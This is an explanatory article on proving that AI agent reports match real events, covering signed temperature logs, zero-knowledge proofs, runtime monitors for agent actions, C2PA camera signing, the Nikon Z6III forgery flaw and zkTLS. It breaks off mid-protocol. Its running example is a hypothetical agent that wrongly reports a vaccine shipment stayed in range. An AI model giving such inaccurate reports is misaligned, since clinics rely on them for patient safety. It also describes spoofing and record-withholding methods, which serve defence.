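# Cryptographic Proof That AI Outputs Match Real Events, and Its Limits

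## What would have to be proved, from the event to the AI's statement

Many modern cryptographic methods let one party prove a fact about data to another party who does not trust the first. A signature can show that a particular device issued a reading, and newer techniques can show that a particular AI model computed a particular output. Researchers now apply both to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, calls outside tools such as databases, and reports on the results. The person who receives the report usually saw neither the event nor the data.

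All of these methods work on data. A sensor must turn a temperature into a number, and someone must turn an English sentence into a formula, before a proof can address either one. Any chain of proofs from an event to an AI's statement about it therefore has an unproved step at each end, and often others in between.

### A vaccine shipment

A carrier spends 48 hours moving a box of vaccine that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. A logger in the box records the temperature every 10 minutes and signs each of the 288 readings. Of these, 287 are within the range and one is 9.1 °C. On arrival, an AI agent reads the data and reports to the clinic that the shipment "stayed between 2 and 8 °C throughout", which contradicts the 9.1 °C reading.

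Most of this equipment is ordinary. The World Health Organization's guidance on temperature loggers, WHO (2024), describes routine manual recording as unreliable and suggests that loggers could be a large improvement. ELPRO, a manufacturer, sells loggers preset to 2 to 8 °C and gives 10 minutes as an example logging interval. A WHO product sheet for another manufacturer's model lists an accuracy of ±0.5 °C and a capacity of 16,129 readings.

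The alarm settings also matter. A reseller's specification sheet, *vaxtag who pqs listed for vaccines*, describes a high alarm that goes off only after 10 hours at 8 °C or above, so a single reading of 9.1 °C would not trigger it. An agent that received the alarm status without the readings would not know about the high reading. It could then take "no alarm" to mean that the temperature stayed in range "throughout", and report this without inventing a number.

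### The links, and a sceptic's question at each

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, breaks down a much smaller claim, an agent's report that the user has three emails from Alice about the deadline. The user has to trust that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that "about the deadline" describes the emails and is not a guess. Each of these can fail separately. The shipment claim involves more steps, from the event to the reading, the signed record, the model's input, the model's output, and finally the statement that a reader takes away.

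A sceptic would ask whether the logger's reading matches the vaccine's temperature. With an accuracy of ±0.5 °C, a reading of 9.1 °C means the sensor was between 8.6 and 9.6 °C, so it was above the limit. A reading of 7.8 °C would not settle whether the limit was exceeded. The logger measures the temperature only where it lies, not in each vial, and records nothing in the ten minutes between readings. Someone could also make its readings misleading, for instance by moving it to another box.

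The proof must show that the signed record contains what the logger measured, with nothing left out. If each reading is signed separately, the carrier can easily delete the 9.1 reading and hand over the other 287, all with valid signatures.

Even if the stored record is complete, the model may not receive all of it. Software usually passes the data to the model, and it may condense the data to save space, for example into hourly averages. If the other five readings in the warm hour were 5.0 °C, the average for that hour is 5.7 °C, and the model gets 48 numbers that all lie within the range, even though nobody has forged any data.

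People tend to merge two questions about the step from model input to model output. The first is whether the model the carrier named, rather than a cheaper substitute, produced this text from this input. The second is whether the text follows from the input.

The last step is how the reader interprets the statement. A clinic may take "throughout" to cover every minute, every vial, and the hours before anyone switched the logger on. If the agent had instead written that no temperature alarm sounded, the statement would be true, but many readers would come away with the same false belief. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) accept as a limit of such methods that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support.

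### Hashes, commitments, signatures and enclaves

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. Change 9.1 to 7.1 in the shipment file and the hash comes out completely different, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. Hashes can also tie a sequence together. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, describes a system in which agents exchange proofs in place of private data, with a log in which each hash covers the one before it:

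h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ∥ entry_i)

Here ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If the logger chained its readings this way and signed the last hash, deleting the 9.1 would be detectable because it would change every hash after it.

A commitment is a short value computed from data that its owner keeps hidden. It must be hiding (it reveals nothing about the data) and binding (the owner cannot later open it to different data). The carrier could publish a commitment to the 288 readings on arrival and reveal the readings only in a dispute. A bare hash would not hide a single temperature, because anyone could hash all 201 values from 0.0 to 20.0 °C and find the match. Gopalakrishna uses the Pedersen commitment, C = vG + rH, where v is the value, r is a random number, and G and H are public elements of a mathematical group. Because r is random, C reveals nothing about v. Opening C to a different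 value would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

To make a digital signature, the logger uses a secret key to compute a tag over the reading, the time and its own serial number. The clinic checks the tag with the matching public key, which cannot make tags. A reading together with its tag is a signed record. A valid tag shows that a holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the box was at that temperature. The logger is an oracle, an outside source that supplies a computation with a fact it cannot derive itself.

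An enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs code isolated from the machine's owner. Suppose the carrier runs the reporting software in an enclave on its own server. The clinic cannot inspect the server, but the processor can hash the program loaded into the enclave and sign a report containing that hash. The clinic compares the hash in this signed report, called an attestation, with the hash of the program both sides agreed on. The attestation certifies which program produced a piece of data but, as Gopalakrishna points out, does not by itself certify what the program received. It would still be valid if the agreed program had been given hourly averages.

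### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The public claim is the statement, x, and the private data that makes it true is the witness, w. A relation R fixes which pairs of statement and witness fit together. In the notation of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about the training of language models, the statements that have a witness form the set L_R = {x | ∃w : (x, w) ∈ R}. Three properties define the proof:

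- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover gets it accepted only with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Formally, one could simulate everything the verifier sees without having the witness.

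Some of these proofs take several rounds of messages. In others, the prover sends a single message, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains. A single-message proof suits a shipping record because the clinic can check it weeks later.

For the shipment, let the public statement consist of a commitment C and the limits 2.0 and 8.0. The witness consists of the readings t_1 to t_288 and the random number r. The relation holds when

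C = Commit(t_1, …, t_288; r) and 2.0 ≤ t_i ≤ 8.0 for every i.

The proof must show that the prover holds a witness, not just that one exists. With a Pedersen commitment, some r fits C for any possible reading, so the existence of a witness proves nothing about which reading was committed. Proof systems such as zk-SNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) give the stronger guarantee, so a carrier that has committed to the 9.1 reading cannot get the claim accepted.

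The range check proves that two differences are not negative, the reading minus the lower limit and the upper limit minus the reading. Each reading is counted in tenths of a degree and has its own commitment. With limits of 2.0 and 8.0 °C, a reading of 5.0 °C gives 50 − 20 = 30 and 80 − 50 = 30, so it passes. A reading of 9.1 °C fails because 80 − 91 = −11. The verifier can compute commitments to the two differences without learning the reading, because Pedersen commitments can be added and subtracted like the numbers inside them. Gopalakrishna applies the same idea to trading, with an agent that proves an order is under a $10 million limit without disclosing that it is for $7.35 million. A proof that a hidden value meets a stated condition is called a predicate proof. Gopalakrishna's 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check on a single virtual processor, and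 its size was 608 bytes.

So the carrier cannot prove that all 288 readings lie in the range, but it can prove that at least 287 do, or that their hourly averages do. Those are valid proofs of other statements, and a clinic that sees only "verified" beside the agent's sentence cannot tell which statement the carrier proved.

The relation R also doesn't specify the vaccine, the box or the date. A carrier that commits to 288 invented readings of 5.0 °C can still prove the range claim, because the proof ties the statement to the committed values but doesn't show where they came from. Gopalakrishna regards this as the main limitation of such systems, more than the computation needed to produce the proofs. R can also require the logger's signature on every reading, but the claim then depends on the logger and its key being trustworthy.

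Errors can also enter when a sentence is translated into a formula. Kekatos and colleagues, writing about automated logic solvers, observe that the guarantee applies to the formula, not to the sentence a human wrote. If the translation is wrong and nobody notices, the result is what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that a bare prediction would not. Zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem.

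The relation can also describe running an entire AI model. A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic proof that a committed model, run on a given input, produces a given output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, adds that the proof should reveal neither the model's weights (its learned numbers) nor the input. Some schemes provide less than full soundness. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) allows a verifier to accept an output that is only approximately correct, meaning it comes from a distribution close to that of the right model.

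### Correct, supported, true

Much confusion about "verified AI" comes from running together three properties of an output: that the computation was correct, that the input supports the output, and that the output is true of the world. A proof of inference addresses the computation only, so a proved output can be false. Basu treats proving the computation and proving that claims rest on evidence as fundamentally different problems, and the shipment bears this out. The properties come apart in nearly every combination:

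| What happens | Computation correct? | Supported by the input? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The named model receives all 288 readings and writes "throughout" | Yes | No | No |
| The logger lies against an ice pack while the vaccine warms to 12 °C; the named model reports that the range held | Yes | Yes | No |
| The carrier substitutes a cheaper model, gives it no readings, and it guesses that one exceeded 8 °C | No | No | Yes |
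| The cheaper model receives all 288 readings and reports the 9.1 °C | No | Yes | Yes |

An output is usually called grounded if identified evidence supports it. An ungrounded output isn't necessarily false, and Basu's experiments give a rough idea of how far grounding and truth diverge. On a benchmark of 1,800 artificial scenarios, claims that Basu's system marked as fully verified against tool results were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. Claims with no tool evidence were still correct 71.2% of the time, though that figure deserves some caution because Basu's table also describes those claims as opinion without a ground truth.

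### Two senses of hallucination

The word hallucination covers both defects. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. In research on summarising documents, a phrase the document didn't support likewise counted as a hallucination, even if it was factually correct. As language models came to answer questions without a source document, the word increasingly meant fluent statements that are factually false.

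Surveys now give the two senses separate names. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses *faithfulness hallucination* for text that conflicts with the model's instructions, its context or its own earlier text, and *factuality hallucination* for text that conflicts with knowledge of the world. In an example of unfaithfulness from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary claims that the regulator rejected it. According to the same paper, researchers have not settled on one classification scheme.

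Liu and colleagues propose to merge the senses of "hallucination" by making the standard of comparison explicit. An evaluator first chooses a reference "world", which may be a document, a database or reality, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. "Throughout" is a hallucination if the reference is the logger's record. If the reference is the vaccine itself, the verdict depends on whether the logger's readings reflect the temperature of the vials. If someone warmed the sensor in a closed hand while the vials stayed at 5 °C, the agent's sentence would contradict its input but happen to be true.

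The merger has a drawback. Suppose the agent adds that the driver kept the doors shut, which the readings neither confirm nor contradict. Liu and colleagues would mark this claim unknown and would not automatically count it as a hallucination, but it would be one under the older usage from summarisation. The older usage is more helpful to a clinic deciding whether to use the vaccine, because an unsupported assurance is a problem even if it turns out to be true.

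### Runtime verification

Proofs and signatures establish facts about data, while runtime verification checks a system's behaviour. The term has a fixed meaning in formal methods, the branch of computer science that applies logic to the correctness of systems. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A program called a monitor reads a finite trace, the sequence of events so far, and returns a verdict. Runtime verification differs from mere monitoring because it checks behaviour against a stated property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that "monitoring" suggests only that someone is observing some behaviour.

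Suppose the property to check is that all 288 readings of the trip lie between 2 and 8 °C. After 100 good readings the right verdict is "inconclusive", since the next one may break the rule. The 9.1 °C reading makes the verdict permanently "false". It could have become "true" only after the 288th good reading. Leucker and Schallhart argue for this third value because a monitor limited to true and false would have to give a misleading answer while the outcome was still open. They contrast this approach, called runtime verification, with model checking, which examines every possible run of a system and needs a precise model of it. Runtime verification needs only the runs that occur, so it works on systems whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Kekatos and colleagues count any pipeline that contains a language model as such a system.

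When applied to AI agents, the phrase usually refers to their actions. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, attaches monitors to tool calls, messages and other visible events, and makes no claim to verify the model's reasoning. In his example, a monitor requires an approval and a recent backup point before an agent repairs a computer system. The agent's own statement that it has approval does not count as evidence. If the software can hold an action until the monitor returns a result, it can block violations as well as record them, which goes beyond the detection in Leucker and Schallhart's definition.

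Ferrando also states exactly when a monitor can succeed. Write obs(τ) for what the monitor sees of a run τ, and b(τ) for the correct answer about that run. An exact monitor exists only if, for any two possible runs τ and τ′,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

No monitor can distinguish two runs that look the same to it, even if they call for different answers. For example, a monitor that receives hourly averages cannot tell the warm hour from an hour of six readings of about 5.7 °C. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from experiments on recorded attacks against agents. The method's value depended as much on what the trace recorded as on what the specification language could express.

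## Sensors that sign their readings, and how signed readings can mislead

For the vaccine shipment, the trace begins in the logger. The logger's signature protects a reading only from the moment of signing. How much the clinic can conclude from the signature depends on where the logger keeps its key and what it signs along with the temperature.

### From the probe to the signature

The probe is typically a small component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A converter turns the resulting voltage into a number, and the logger's firmware (its built-in software) passes that number on for signing. Anyone who alters the voltage or the firmware can get a valid signature on a false number.

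A well-designed logger keeps its secret key in a secure element, a chip that generates the key internally, signs what the firmware sends it, and has no command for exporting the key. Without this chip, someone could copy the key from the logger's memory and sign invented readings on a laptop, and the clinic could not tell. The manufacturer also issues a certificate, a short signed document linking the logger's public key to its serial number. The clinic needs only the manufacturer's public key, which it uses to check the certificate. It then checks the readings with the logger's public key, which is in the certificate.

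A signature on the bare value "5.0" would be nearly useless, because the carrier could attach it to any box on any day. The logger therefore signs the value together with its context. For reading number i:

m_i = (serial number, trip number, i, time, temperature)

h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ∥ m_i)

σ_i = Sign(sk, h_i)

Here sk is the secret key and σ_i is the signature. The counter i rises by one with each reading and cannot go back, even if someone removes the battery. The middle line is the hash chain described earlier. The signed data should also include the firmware version and the last calibration date, though once per trip is enough.

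### Finding a withheld reading

Suppose the 9.1 °C reading is number 170, taken a little over 28 hours into the trip, and the carrier withholds it. The signatures on the other 287 readings are still valid, so checking them doesn't reveal that one is missing.

Signed times help somewhat, because they show a 20-minute gap between two readings that would usually be 10 minutes apart. The carrier can reply that the logger skipped a reading, perhaps because of a weak battery. A counter rules out that explanation, because the logger advances it only when it signs a record. The numbers run 168, 169, 171, 172, so the logger must have signed a record 170. Either the logger lost that record afterwards or someone withheld it. The clinic still doesn't know that the missing value was 9.1 °C, but it knows a record is missing and can ask the carrier about it.

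The counter doesn't reveal readings missing from the end of the record. If the high reading had been number 288, the carrier could hand over 1 to 287 with no break in the numbering. The clinic might expect 288 readings from 48 hours at 10-minute intervals, but it can also query the logger directly. When the shipment arrives, the clinic sends the logger a new random number, and the logger signs it together with its current count and latest hash. The carrier can't substitute an earlier reply because it wouldn't contain that number.

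A similar exchange at dispatch establishes the starting count and the logger's serial number. If the serial number weren't established then, a carrier could put two loggers in different corners of the box and hand over whichever record looked better, and that record would still be complete and correctly signed.

The hash chain guards against replacement. Suppose the carrier gets the logger to sign a second record numbered 170, this time with a temperature of 5.0 °C. If the logger signs each record separately, the carrier can swap the new one in. In a chain, the swap changes the hash that record 171 builds on, so the carrier would need new signatures on all 119 records from 170 to 288. Even with those signatures, the clinic could detect the swap if it had received one of the later original hashes during the trip.

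Counters matter even more when the readings stay hidden. Suppose the relation in a zero-knowledge proof requires 288 validly signed readings between 2 and 8 °C but doesn't check their counter values. The carrier can then use one good reading twice in place of the bad one, and the clinic can't spot the duplicate because it sees no readings. To prevent this, the relation has to require the counter values 1 to 288, each exactly once.

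### What a timestamp shows

A signed timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that supplied it. In announcing a photo authentication system for news organisations, due to start in May 2026, Canon cautions that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may not match the true time. Mistakes about time can also delay signing, because certificates are valid only between set dates. In *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*, forum user snapsy (2025) traced a delay in one camera's signing to firmware that read a certificate's GMT start time as local time. In New York in summer, a certificate valid from 14:00 GMT should work from 10:00 local time, but that camera would have waited until 14:00 local time.

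An outside timestamping authority removes some of this dependence. It receives the hash of a file, adds the time from its own clock, and signs both. Canon's system adds such timestamps. A timestamp proves that the data existed by a certain time, though the data could be much older.

The random number that the clinic sends at dispatch sets the earliest time the logger could have signed the records, provided the logger includes it in the first link of the chain. If the clinic sends it at 08:00 on Monday and the authority timestamps the last hash at 08:00 on Wednesday, the logger must have signed all 288 records within those 48 hours. The evidence for exactly when the 9.1 °C reading occurred within that window still depends on the logger's clock.

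### C2PA, the standard for cameras

Camera makers have adopted a common format for signing photos. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, C2PA (2025), calls its signed record a Content Credential or manifest. The record is cryptographically bound to a file and documents the file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it.

A camera's manifest contains entries called assertions, such as the capture time, the camera model and a hash of the image data. It also contains a claim, which lists the hashes of the assertions, and the camera signs this claim. If someone changes a pixel, the image no longer matches its hash. If they also change the recorded hash, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they then change the claim, the signature is no longer valid.

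According to Nikon's service page, the signed data include the date, the time and the camera, and signing reduces the number of shots the camera can take in a continuous burst. Signing may also cost money. Sony opened its service to individual photographers in December 2026, and according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*, the signing licence costs $24.99 a year in the United States, plus a free or paid subscription for sharing the results. Sony puts those results on a web page because social media platforms often strip the manifest from uploaded photos, which also makes a missing manifest weak evidence of forgery.

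According to C2PA, its credentials show whether provenance data is well formed and untampered, not whether it is true. If someone edits a file without updating its record, C2PA also allows a later program to attach a new credential, and people can then trust the file based on that latest signer. A valid credential may therefore come from a camera at capture or from a program months later, so a reader has to check who signed it.

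The standard also deals with one file at a time. A photographer who takes 40 pictures of a demonstration and publishes the only one that shows violence can give it a valid credential, and that credential need not include any record of the other 39.

### Proving that a published image is a permitted edit

News photos rarely appear exactly as the camera saved them. An editor may crop a picture, shrink it or blur a child's face. Any of these edits changes the hash, so readers can no longer check the camera's signature against what they see. In C2PA, the editing software records the edit and signs a new manifest, and readers have to trust that software. The editor could publish the original as well, but that would expose the child's face.

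A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. The public statement consists of the published image y, the permitted edit f and the camera's public key. The witness is the original image x with its signature σ. The relation holds when

σ is a valid signature on Hash(x), and y = f(x).

For a crop, the second condition means that every published pixel equals the pixel at the corresponding place in the original. Other edits involve rounding. A common formula for turning colour into grey is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, but proof systems work with whole numbers. The prover instead shows that

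299 × red + 587 × green + 114 × blue = 1000 × grey + s, with 0 ≤ s < 1000.

For a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50, the left side is 124,200, so grey is 124 and s is 200. The condition on s is a range check like the one on the temperatures.

Proving the hash usually takes the most computation, because the proof has to cover every byte of the original, even if the published crop is small. For years this limited the method to tiny pictures. *PhotoProof* (2016), by Naveh and Tromer, introduced the idea and needed about five minutes for an image of 128 × 128 pixels. *ZK-IMG* (2022), by Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, handled high-definition images and allowed several edits in a row without revealing the versions in between.

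Two systems published in 2025 can handle photos as large as those from professional cameras. *VIMz*, by Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh, processes an image row by row, using a technique called folding to merge the check on each new row into a running check of constant size. This keeps memory use to about 10 GB for a 33-megapixel image. *VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, proved edits to a 90-megabyte photo in just over 13 minutes, using about $0.54 of rented computing, and checking the proof took less than a second. The time fell to just over three minutes when the signer did more of the work, an arrangement that suits a company's servers better than a camera.

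A newspaper could manage that for its main pictures. The cameras may be a larger obstacle. These systems get much of their speed from hash functions designed for proofs, but C2PA cameras use standard ones such as SHA-256, so manufacturers would have to change what their cameras sign.

Someone must also decide which edits to permit. A crop can cut out the person a soldier is aiming at. Averaging the temperature record by hour is also an edit, and it would hide the 9.1 °C even if the carrier proved it had done the averaging correctly. The proof also relies on the original signature. If a camera signs a picture it never took, every permitted edit of that picture will get a valid proof too.

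### The Nikon Z6III

This happened to Nikon in September 2025. On 27 August, Nikon (2025) had released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III, the company's first camera to support the Nikon Authenticity Service. Owners applied for a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and loaded it into the camera, which then added signed C2PA data to their photos. Nikon said this would let them prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera. It noted in a footnote that images edited inside the camera would not carry the data.

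About a week later Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode merges several frames into one photo and can take one of them from the memory card, but the firmware did not check whether that frame had its own credential. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack took a frame from his uncertified Z6III showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and used the certified camera to merge it with a black frame shot with the lens cap on. The certified camera signed the combined picture, and the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA, accepted it.

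In the following weeks, Horshack had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. According to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, this was an exact digital copy of image data he had converted into Nikon's raw format, not a photograph of a screen. The colours came out almost monochrome, which Horshack blamed on his unfinished conversion software rather than a limit in the method.

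The signature correctly showed that the certified camera's firmware had produced the file, so Horshack had not broken the cryptography. But readers and checking tools treated the signature as a sign that light entering that camera had formed the picture. Merging a stored frame looks much like the in-camera editing that Nikon had excluded, but the firmware evidently treated the result as a new photo. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could make the multiple-exposure mode reject frames without credentials, or leave the mode's images unsigned.

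Nikon suspended the service on 5 September in a notice quoted by PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*. The notice did not describe the fault. Nikon stopped issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, which then deleted the certificate. A forger with such a camera could therefore keep signing images by keeping it offline.

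Later that month Nikon emailed its registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. The email said that credentials on the affected images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This applied to genuine photographs as well as Horshack's forged picture of a pug. Nikon had little choice, since forged and genuine pictures carried the same kind of valid signature. If a thief steals a key on a known date, trusted timestamps can sometimes keep earlier signatures valid, but this flaw had been in the firmware since the first day of the service.

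### Why checking tools kept accepting the images

Revoking a certificate does not change the photos already signed with it. Each signature still matches its image, and the certificate still leads back to a trusted issuer. A checking tool must consult an up-to-date list or query a server to detect the revocation.

Horshack explained in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* that the C2PA software could check for revoked certificates, but the available tools did not do so by default. When he turned the check on, his forged images failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make it the default. heise online's *Photo news* suggests that C2PA probably had no plan for recalling certificates worldwide. Horshack's account is more convincing because he tested the feature, although the effect was the same either way for someone using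 an ordinary checking website.

A developer might leave such a check off because it needs an internet connection, can reveal to the issuer which photographer's certificate someone is looking up, and requires a rule for when the server doesn't respond. In docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, a 2026 version of the C2PA software library, the online lookup still depends on a policy setting. Two tools that use the library can therefore give different verdicts on the same photo.

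Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* argues that such a system must be completely secure against unusual cases, and blames Nikon for not having reliable outside testers. heise online says no system can offer absolute protection, and proposes that camera makers check one another's new firmware. The second view is more realistic, given how many modes a modern camera has for combining and processing images. Both favor outside review, however, and a reviewer who traced every route by which image data could reach the signing step would have found the multiple exposure mode. heise online also says the harm was probably minor, because few people used the credentials.

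The service was still off almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more*, published on 25 August 2026. Nikon released its next firmware for the camera, version 2.01, in mid-October. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists changes to remote shooting, lens support, exposure and autofocus, but none to provenance or multiple exposure.

### Deceiving a sensor that works as designed

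New firmware could repair the Z6III, but it could not solve the problem of a camera photographing a screen, because the camera really took that picture. The date, time and model in the manifest may all be accurate even when the viewer mistakes the image on the screen for a real scene.

heise online argues that photographing a screen gains a forger little, since the credentials can also show who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the US president by an unknown person in a small German town would convince nobody. This works for famous people and known photographers. It works less well for an anonymous picture of a flooded street, which someone could photograph from a monitor in a house round the corner.

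The equivalent for the shipment is a logger next to an ice pack, which signs a reading of 4 °C while the vials warm to 12 °C. This can happen by accident, since a packer may put the logger wherever there is room.

A miscalibrated logger can mislead in a similar way even if nobody moves anything. A logger that reads 1.5 °C too low records 7.6 °C when the air is at 9.1 °C, and the carrier can then honestly prove that all 288 readings lie in the range. If the logger reads 1.5 °C too high, it records 9.1 °C when the air is at 7.6 °C, and the clinic may throw away good vaccine. Because sensors drift, a calibration certificate describes the logger's accuracy only on the day of the test.

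A nearby transmitter can cause a logger to sign a false location. Satellite positioning receivers work out where they are from the arrival times of very faint radio signals, and most civilian signals carry nothing to show that they come from a satellite. The transmitter can send stronger imitations, and the receiver then calculates a false position. Many devices also set their clocks from these signals, so the imitations can falsify the signed time too.

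Sensors can respond to things they were never meant to measure. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues played sound at 20 models of accelerometer, the tiny motion sensors found in phones and in loggers that record shocks. Sound at the right pitch makes the moving part inside the chip vibrate, and the chip outputs motion that never happened. The researchers could distort the output of 75% of the models and control it to some degree in 65%. They worked at close range and knew the details of each chip, so the percentages don't measure the danger to an ordinary shipment, but the experiments show that an attacker can falsify a reading before it is digitized and signed. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues used radio interference to show a similar weakness in temperature sensors, testing equipment that included an infant incubator.

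### Countermeasures and what each still assumes

To detect photographs of screens, Sony's cameras record how far away the parts of the scene are at the moment of capture, and its checking service tests whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat display or print. The service for individuals covers still images from ten camera models, and TV Technology's *Key Components of Sony’s Camera Authenticity Solution Now Support Video* reports that news organisations can also use the depth check on video. Mynavi News' *ソニー、写真が実際にカメラで撮影されたことを証明する「Camera Verify」。個人でも利用可能に* (2026) notes that a positive result does not guarantee that what the photo shows is true. A scene staged with actors would pass the depth check, and so would a photo of last year's flood that carries the wrong date because the camera's clock was wrong. The check also assumes that the depth data and the picture come from the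 same exposure, which is the sort of link that failed in Nikon's multiple-exposure mode.

In the vaccine box, a second temperature probe in the opposite corner would reveal the ice pack's effect, since one probe would read 4 °C and the other 12 °C. A light sensor could show that someone had opened the lid, and an accelerometer could show that someone had moved the logger. Several sensors help only if the same cause doesn't distort all their readings. Two probes from the same badly calibrated batch give the same wrong temperature, and the same ice pack cools two probes placed side by side. When the readings conflict, the clinic knows that something is wrong but not which probe to trust.

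A satellite receiver in a lorry, for example, can similarly check its position against nearby mobile phone masts, or against how far the lorry could have travelled since the last reading. Galileo, the European satellite system, also authenticates its navigation messages, so a transmitter can no longer simply invent them. But an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, because the messages remain authentic.

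A carrier can fix the logger to the box with a numbered seal that breaks if someone removes the logger, and some secure devices erase their keys when someone opens the case. The seal is useful only if one person records its number at dispatch, another examines it on arrival, and it is hard to copy. Even an intact seal shows only that the logger stayed in place, and someone could still have pushed an ice pack against the logger.

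The clinic can still open the box, see where the logger lies and measure the vials with its own thermometer. Testing the logger against a reference thermometer afterwards would reveal the 1.5 °C error, and the clinic could correct all 288 readings if it assumes the error was constant throughout the trip.

The thermometer shows only the temperature on arrival. Many vaccines also carry a vaccine vial monitor, a label that gradually changes colour with heat and so reflects the hours before arrival. Unlike the logger, it is attached to the vial, so nobody can leave it beside an ice pack while the vaccine warms up elsewhere. But it responds to accumulated heat, so ten minutes at 9.1 °C would leave no visible mark. It also doesn't register freezing, which a badly placed ice pack can cause and which can ruin some vaccines. When the staff member types "vials in good condition" into the clinic's system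 and signs the entry, the clinic has another signed record, for which a person acted as the sensor.

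## Authenticated data from websites, databases and software tools

An AI agent that reports on a shipment may never receive the logger's signed readings. Most agents learn about events by opening a web page, querying a database or calling another software tool, and they usually get back unsigned plain text. Suppose a freight broker runs the agent in the vaccine example. The carrier's tracking page lists the highest temperature as 5.7 °C because it uses hourly averages, and the agent tells the clinic that the shipment stayed in range. The clinic never saw the page, and a screenshot from the broker wouldn't prove what it showed, because anyone can edit a screenshot.

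### Why an encrypted web session proves nothing to others

Browsers and agents connect to most websites through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A session starts with a handshake, in which the server sends its certificate and signs a fresh public key to assure the client that it has reached the right site. Client and server then calculate the same secret and derive session keys from it. From then on they use only these shared keys, which are much faster to use than signatures. The server uses them to encrypt the page and compute a short tag, called a message authentication code (MAC), that reveals any change made on the way.

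The broker can trust the tag because only the broker and the server hold the key, and the broker knows that it didn't write the page itself. The clinic can't rule out that the broker did. If the page had said 9.1 °C, the broker could have changed it to 5.7, computed a valid tag for the altered page and encrypted the result. The server's signature doesn't help the clinic, because it covers the handshake and not the page.

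Adding a zero-knowledge proof after an encrypted session doesn't prove that the data came from the website. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a deliberately naive protocol, in which the user records the session and then proves that it decrypts to a page with valid tags that meets some condition. The proof is mathematically sound, but the user had the keys and could have encrypted anything.

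The website could solve the problem by signing its pages. Zhang and colleagues object that every site would have to change its software and could refuse to sign data it didn't want its users to export. These objections are weaker inside a company, which can have its own databases and tools sign each result they return.

### Adding a second party to the session

The alternative is to withhold part of the key from the user until it is too late to forge anything. According to TLSNotary (2025), a project that develops this kind of software, the idea goes back to a post by Dan Smidt on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. The early version needed TLS versions that are now obsolete. DECO made the idea work with modern TLS without changes to the website, and people now call these methods zkTLS.

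In DECO, the agent and a second party, the verifier, jointly act as the client. The connection looks ordinary to the server.

1. The server sends its certificate and a signed public key, Y_S = s_S·G. Here s_S is the server's secret number and G is a public point on an elliptic curve.
2. The verifier checks both, picks its own secret s_V and sends s_V·G to the agent. The agent picks a secret s_P and sends the server the sum, Y_P = s_P·G + s_V·G.
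3. The server computes the session secret Z = s_S·Y_P. The agent can compute s_P·Y_S and the verifier s_V·Y_S. These add up to Z, but neither of them knows Z.
4. The agent and the verifier turn their shares of Z into shares of the session keys. They use secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing each other the inputs.
5. The agent sends its request, with the verifier's help in computing the tag, and the server returns the encrypted page.
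6. The agent passes the encrypted page to the verifier. Only then does the verifier release its share of the MAC key.
7. The agent checks the tags and proves to the verifier whatever it wants to show about the page.

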